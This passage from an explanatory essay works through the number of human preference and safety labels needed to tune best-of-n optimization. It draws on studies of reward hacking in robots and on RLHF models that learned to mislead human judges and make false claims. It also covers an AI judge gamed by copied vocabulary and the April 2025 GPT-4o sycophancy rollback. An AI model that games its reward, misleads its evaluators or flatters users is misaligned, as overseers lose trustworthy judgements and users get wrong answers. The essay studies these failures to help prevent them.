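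The last four rows count only what the judges earn, so a company that hires through an agency would pay more. The first three rows agree with *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), which puts the price of a human preference label at between $1 and more than $10. At the 30 cents per label that Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, the year's labels would cost $28,800.

Rates for similar work also differ between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs found one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and another advertising $24.

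Expert labels can be as noisy as cheaper ones. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as the labellers who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues. A company that pays 78 times as much per label for judges who can recognize a bad contract or a wrong diagnosis may therefore need just as many labels.

The company could save far more labels by using one setting for all 20 kinds of task, which would cut the yearly total from 96,000 to 4,800. In the invented example, a setting that misses a peak by e loses 5e² percentage points. If the peaks of the 20 tasks have a standard deviation of v around their average, a shared setting at that average loses 5v² points per task on average. With v = 0.3, the average loss is 0.45 points, but a task whose peak lies 0.8 from the average would lose 3.2 points. One round of separate searches, with 8,000 labels,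 would show the company roughly how far apart the peaks are.

### When old labels mislead

A label reflects the users, the model and the proxy in place when the company collected it. If users start asking harder questions, the answers at a given proxy rank may be worse than before. Even reweighted best-of-n labels become unreliable when the company replaces the model that writes the answers. The company can still use them with a new reward model, but the peak may move.

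The company's own repairs also cause drift. Wahi distinguishes optimizing against a fixed evaluator from optimizing against one that developers repair after each exploit, with the system then adapting to the repair. In the second case, every repair creates a new curve. Changes that leave n the same can also matter. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

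Averaging labels from several updates reduces noise but makes the estimate lag behind the peak. To work out the best compromise, suppose that the peak moves at each update by an independent random amount with standard deviation q, and that one batch of labels locates it with error variance v. The company averages the last k estimates. The most recent move affects all but the newest estimate, the move before it all but the newest two, and so on. The i-th most recent move therefore adds (k − i)/k of its size to the error, and the total variance is

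v/k + q²(k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k) ≈ v/k + q²k/3.

The first term falls as k increases and the second rises. They balance at k = √(3v)/q.

In the invented example, 400 labels comparing settings 1.6 apart measure the split with a standard error of 2.5 points. Moving the peak by 1 changes the split by 16 points, so the standard error of the peak's location is 0.156, and v is the square of that, 0.0244. If q is 0.1, the best k is about 3. The last column shows how long the average takes to recover if the peak suddenly moves by 0.8, ignoring noise.

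| Updates averaged | Typical error in location | Average shortfall, in points | Updates until the loss is under a point after a sudden move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 6 |

All these average shortfalls are far below one point, so a company with slow drift could collect fewer labels. If it collected 100 per update and averaged over five updates, the shortfall would be about 0.16 points and the yearly total would fall to 24,000 labels. This assumes the curve is symmetric. The company would also need three updates to recover from the sudden move, and it might do better to discard its old labels during that time.

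### Checking instead of searching

A company can also leave the setting alone and check that it still works. It compares a setting 0.8 below the current one with a setting 0.8 above it. If the current setting is at the peak, people split evenly. If the peak has moved by e, the split shifts by 0.16e. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the move, the check takes

1.96/(0.16e)² = 77/e² labels.

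Detecting a move of 0.45, which causes a loss of one point, takes about 380 labels. That is almost as many as the 400 labels used in the search, which consists of only two such comparisons. A check saves labels only if the company is looking for larger losses or its searches use more labels. For example, detecting a move of 0.8, which causes a loss of 3.2 points, takes 120 labels.

Let C be the number of labels in a check, S the number in a search, and P the probability that the check leads to a search. Checking first takes C + PS labels on average, which is fewer than searching every time if P is less than 1 − C/S. With C = 120 and S = 400, this holds when P is below 70%. If one check in ten leads to a search, the average is 160 labels, or 38,400 a year for the 240 combinations of task and update.

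A 120-label check saves labels, but it has only about a 35% chance of detecting a 0.45 move in the peak, so a company that checks monthly would lose a point for about three months before it reacted. False alarms would also trigger about 12 unnecessary searches a year. After a change that is very likely to have moved the peak, such as a new model, the company should skip the check and search immediately.

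### Failures that an average hides

Two systems can have the same preference rate even if one occasionally gives an answer that could kill someone. If 0.1% of answers are that bad, they lower the preference rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and detecting a difference that small takes nearly two million labels. The company should instead ask reviewers whether each answer is a severe failure.

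Suppose the true failure rate is p and reviewers find no failures in m independent answers. The probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^m. Any p for which this is below 5% is implausible, so the upper limit on p at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, and hence p ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m.

To show that failures are rarer than 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean labels. If reviewers find one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate for m labels rises from 3/m to 4.7/m, so the company needs about 4,700 labels. If all 400 labels from one search were clean, they would only show that the failure rate is below 0.75%.

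A safe system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.03%, a sample of 3,000 is clean only 41% of the time. For a 90% chance of a clean sample, the rate has to be about 0.0035%, nearly 30 times lower than the rate the company wants to rule out.

Testing each kind of task separately at every update would take 720,000 labels a year, more than seven times the number needed to set the optimization strength. If the company spreads 3,000 labels over all 20 tasks, each gets 150, which is only enough to put an upper bound of 2% on any one task's failure rate.

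The reviewers also have to look at answers from the setting in use, because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the original model. If 0.1% of the original model's answers are severe failures and the proxy ranks them highest, best-of-34 returns a severe failure 3.3% of the time. If reviewers recognize only half of the failures they see, the limit doubles to 6/m.

### When overshooting costs more than undershooting

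So far the best setting has been the estimated peak, because the invented curve falls equally on both sides. If a curve falls more steeply above the peak, the company should choose a setting below the estimated peak.

On the lopsided curve, the loss is 0.05x² at a distance x below the peak and 0.20x² at the same distance above it. If the company's estimate of the peak is unbiased, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s, the company minimizes its expected loss by aiming 0.55s below the estimate. Lowering the setting slightly increases the loss when the setting is below the peak and reduces it when the setting is above. The slopes are 0.10x and 0.40x, so these effects cancel when the average distance below the peak is four times the average distance above, with each distance counted as zero when the setting is on the other side.

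A cliff calls for a wider margin. Suppose the curve is the original parabola up to its peak, but every setting above the peak is worse by a further 12.8 points, the whole gain from optimization. If the company aims b below its estimate, its average shortfall is

0.05(b² + s²) + 0.128 × (probability of landing above the peak).

| Curve above the peak | Standard error of the estimate | Best margin | Shortfall with no margin, in points | Shortfall with the best margin |
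|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as steep | 0.31 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Four times as steep | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cliff | 0.31 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Cliff | 0.16 | 0.33 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

Quadrupling the labels halves the standard error, which reduces the shortfall from 2.4 points to 0.9 if the company leaves a margin. Without a margin, more labels hardly help, because the company's setting ends up above the cliff half the time however precise its estimate is. A company that doesn't know the shape of the curve above its setting has good reason to leave a margin, because it loses only 0.45 points by staying 0.3 below a smooth peak.

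### Outcomes that favour different settings

Severe failures can also become more common while average quality is still rising. Suppose that, in the invented example, each increase of 1 in d adds one percentage point to the rate of harmful answers, and that the company considers one harmful answer as bad as losing four preferences. Increasing d is then worthwhile only while the slope of the preference curve, 0.16 − 0.10d, is above 0.04. The best d falls from 1.6 to 1.2, and the best n from 34 to about 10.

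*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of outcome in simulated robots. The study used a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. At each decision, the system sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements, predicted the result of each in a simulator, and carried out the one with the highest score. The score weighted safety and task progress equally. The researchers added errors to the predictions, for example by randomly shifting objects by about 10 centimetres or making the simulated arm respond too strongly.

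On average over 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates (n) from 1 to 75 still raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With perfect predictions, the share with a violation fell to 4.5%.

Results differed greatly between individual tasks. When the task was to place a banana and the simulated arm responded too weakly, the robot finished the task in every run, but violations rose from 40% of runs at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50. A team that measured only completion would have seen no reason to prefer the smaller n. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75 with no violations, so a team that measured only safety would have missed the decline.

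These two results come from ten runs per setting, and Khattar and colleagues picked such examples after seeing the data. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%. A larger comparison, with 18 repetitions of each task, is more reliable. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, when the predictions overstated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 77% at n = 30 to 64% at n = 75, and violations rose from 13% to 20%.

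With random errors in object positions, the researchers excluded movements that the same simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe still rose from 95 to 161 as n increased from 5 to 75, because more candidates gave the system more chances to find a dangerous movement that the simulator predicted to be safe.

Soft best-of-n helped somewhat, but no single strength was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of error. Khattar and colleagues also fitted the weights on safety and progress to maximize the average true score. With errors in object positions, the fit gave safety a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7% and violations from 8.5% to 9.2%, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the fitted weights made both outcomes worse.

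A company that cares about two outcomes therefore has to decide how to trade them off before it searches for a setting. It can give each outcome a weight, as in the calculation with d = 1.2, or choose the setting with the best preference rate among those whose failure rate is below a fixed limit. The second rule doesn't require a weight for failures, but the company needs enough labels to show that a setting meets the limit.

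### People who approve wrong answers

All the label counts so far are based on the assumption that human judgement measures true quality. That assumption fails if optimization makes answers more convincing without making them better.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The researchers knew which answers were correct.

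| Task | Source of the proxy reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed those tests and were harder to read.

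The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious faults in the training. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but not tell whether it was true. In about 87% of cases, the extract shown to the model in training was too short for it to work out the answer. When the critics corrected these faults for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model.

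The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does not show that people can see through a model that has learned to persuade. A company also can't be sure that its own reward model has all the information it needs. Other experiments point to the same danger. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for changing a listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps against a stubborn listener, it made more than six false claims per game, up from about one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations in favour of an answer led people to accept more wrong answers, while explanations that gave points on both sides produced the least misplaced trust.

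Selection alone can have a similar effect, even if no answer becomes more persuasive. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones. If a fraction α of all answers is correct, the share of passing answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε/[α + (1 − α)ε].

With ε = 5%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 5% when half of all answers are correct but 71% when only 2% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) observed this pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had passed, the share they found wrong rose from 28% to 35% to 49% as the number of attempts needed to get a pass increased. A setting that works on easy tasks may therefore look equally good on hard ones while returning many more wrong answers.

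### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

Suppose that the preference rate in the invented example also includes a bias of 0.03d, because stronger optimization makes answers more persuasive. People's choices then follow

0.50 + 0.19d − 0.05d²,

which peaks at d = 1.9. The company would measure a preference rate of 68.1% there, although the rate without the bias is 62.4%. More labels would shrink the random error around 68.1% but leave the difference of 5.7 points. By the 77th label, the bias is already as large as the standard error.

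The bias harms the choice of setting less than it distorts the measurement. In this example, the company loses only 0.45 points by choosing 1.9. A bias that was the same at every setting would not move the peak. The loss grows with the square of the bias's slope, so with a bias of 0.08d, the company would choose 2.4 and lose 3.2 points.

The usual checks of agreement between judges would miss such a bias, because judges who make the same mistake agree with each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about shared working conditions, which can push many judges in the same direction.

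A preference for agreeable answers is one likely source of bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows, in an idealized model, that training makes a system agree with users more if the judges systematically prefer agreement, and less if they prefer the opposite. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in three collections of real human preferences. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

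To find a bias, a company needs some answers whose quality it can establish independently, for instance with a program or experts who have unlimited time. It can then collect wrong answers at a low and a high setting and measure how often ordinary judges approve them. If approval rose from 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' first experiment, about 63 wrong answers at each setting would be enough to detect the change with 80% power. Detecting a rise of five points would take about 1,500 at each setting.

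### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

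Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Others were more worried about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the trial than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

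A larger trial would probably not have changed that decision. The trial measured users' ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model, so users' preference for agreeable answers could bias it in the same way as the new reward signal. More users would have made the result more precise without removing that bias. The expert testers were a much smaller group, but they judged the model by different standards.

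Within two days of the full release, the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. To prevent the problem, the company would have had to catch it with labels collected before release. Once the model was in use, how long the problem affected users depended on how quickly the company detected it and on its ability to restore the previous version.

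OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These commitments don't include a minimum number of testers, conversations or labels.

A required number of human evaluations would not mean much on its own in a law or a company's safety framework. Four hundred preference labels can detect a difference of seven percentage points with 80% power, and 400 safety reviews that find no severe failures can put an upper limit of 0.75% on the severe failure rate, but neither would reveal a bias that all the judges share. Timing also matters, because a rule that required 3,000 safety reviews a year would let a company spread them over 12 monthly updates, with 250 for each. If those 250 reviews found no severe failures, they would put an upper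 limit of only 1.2% on that update's failure rate.
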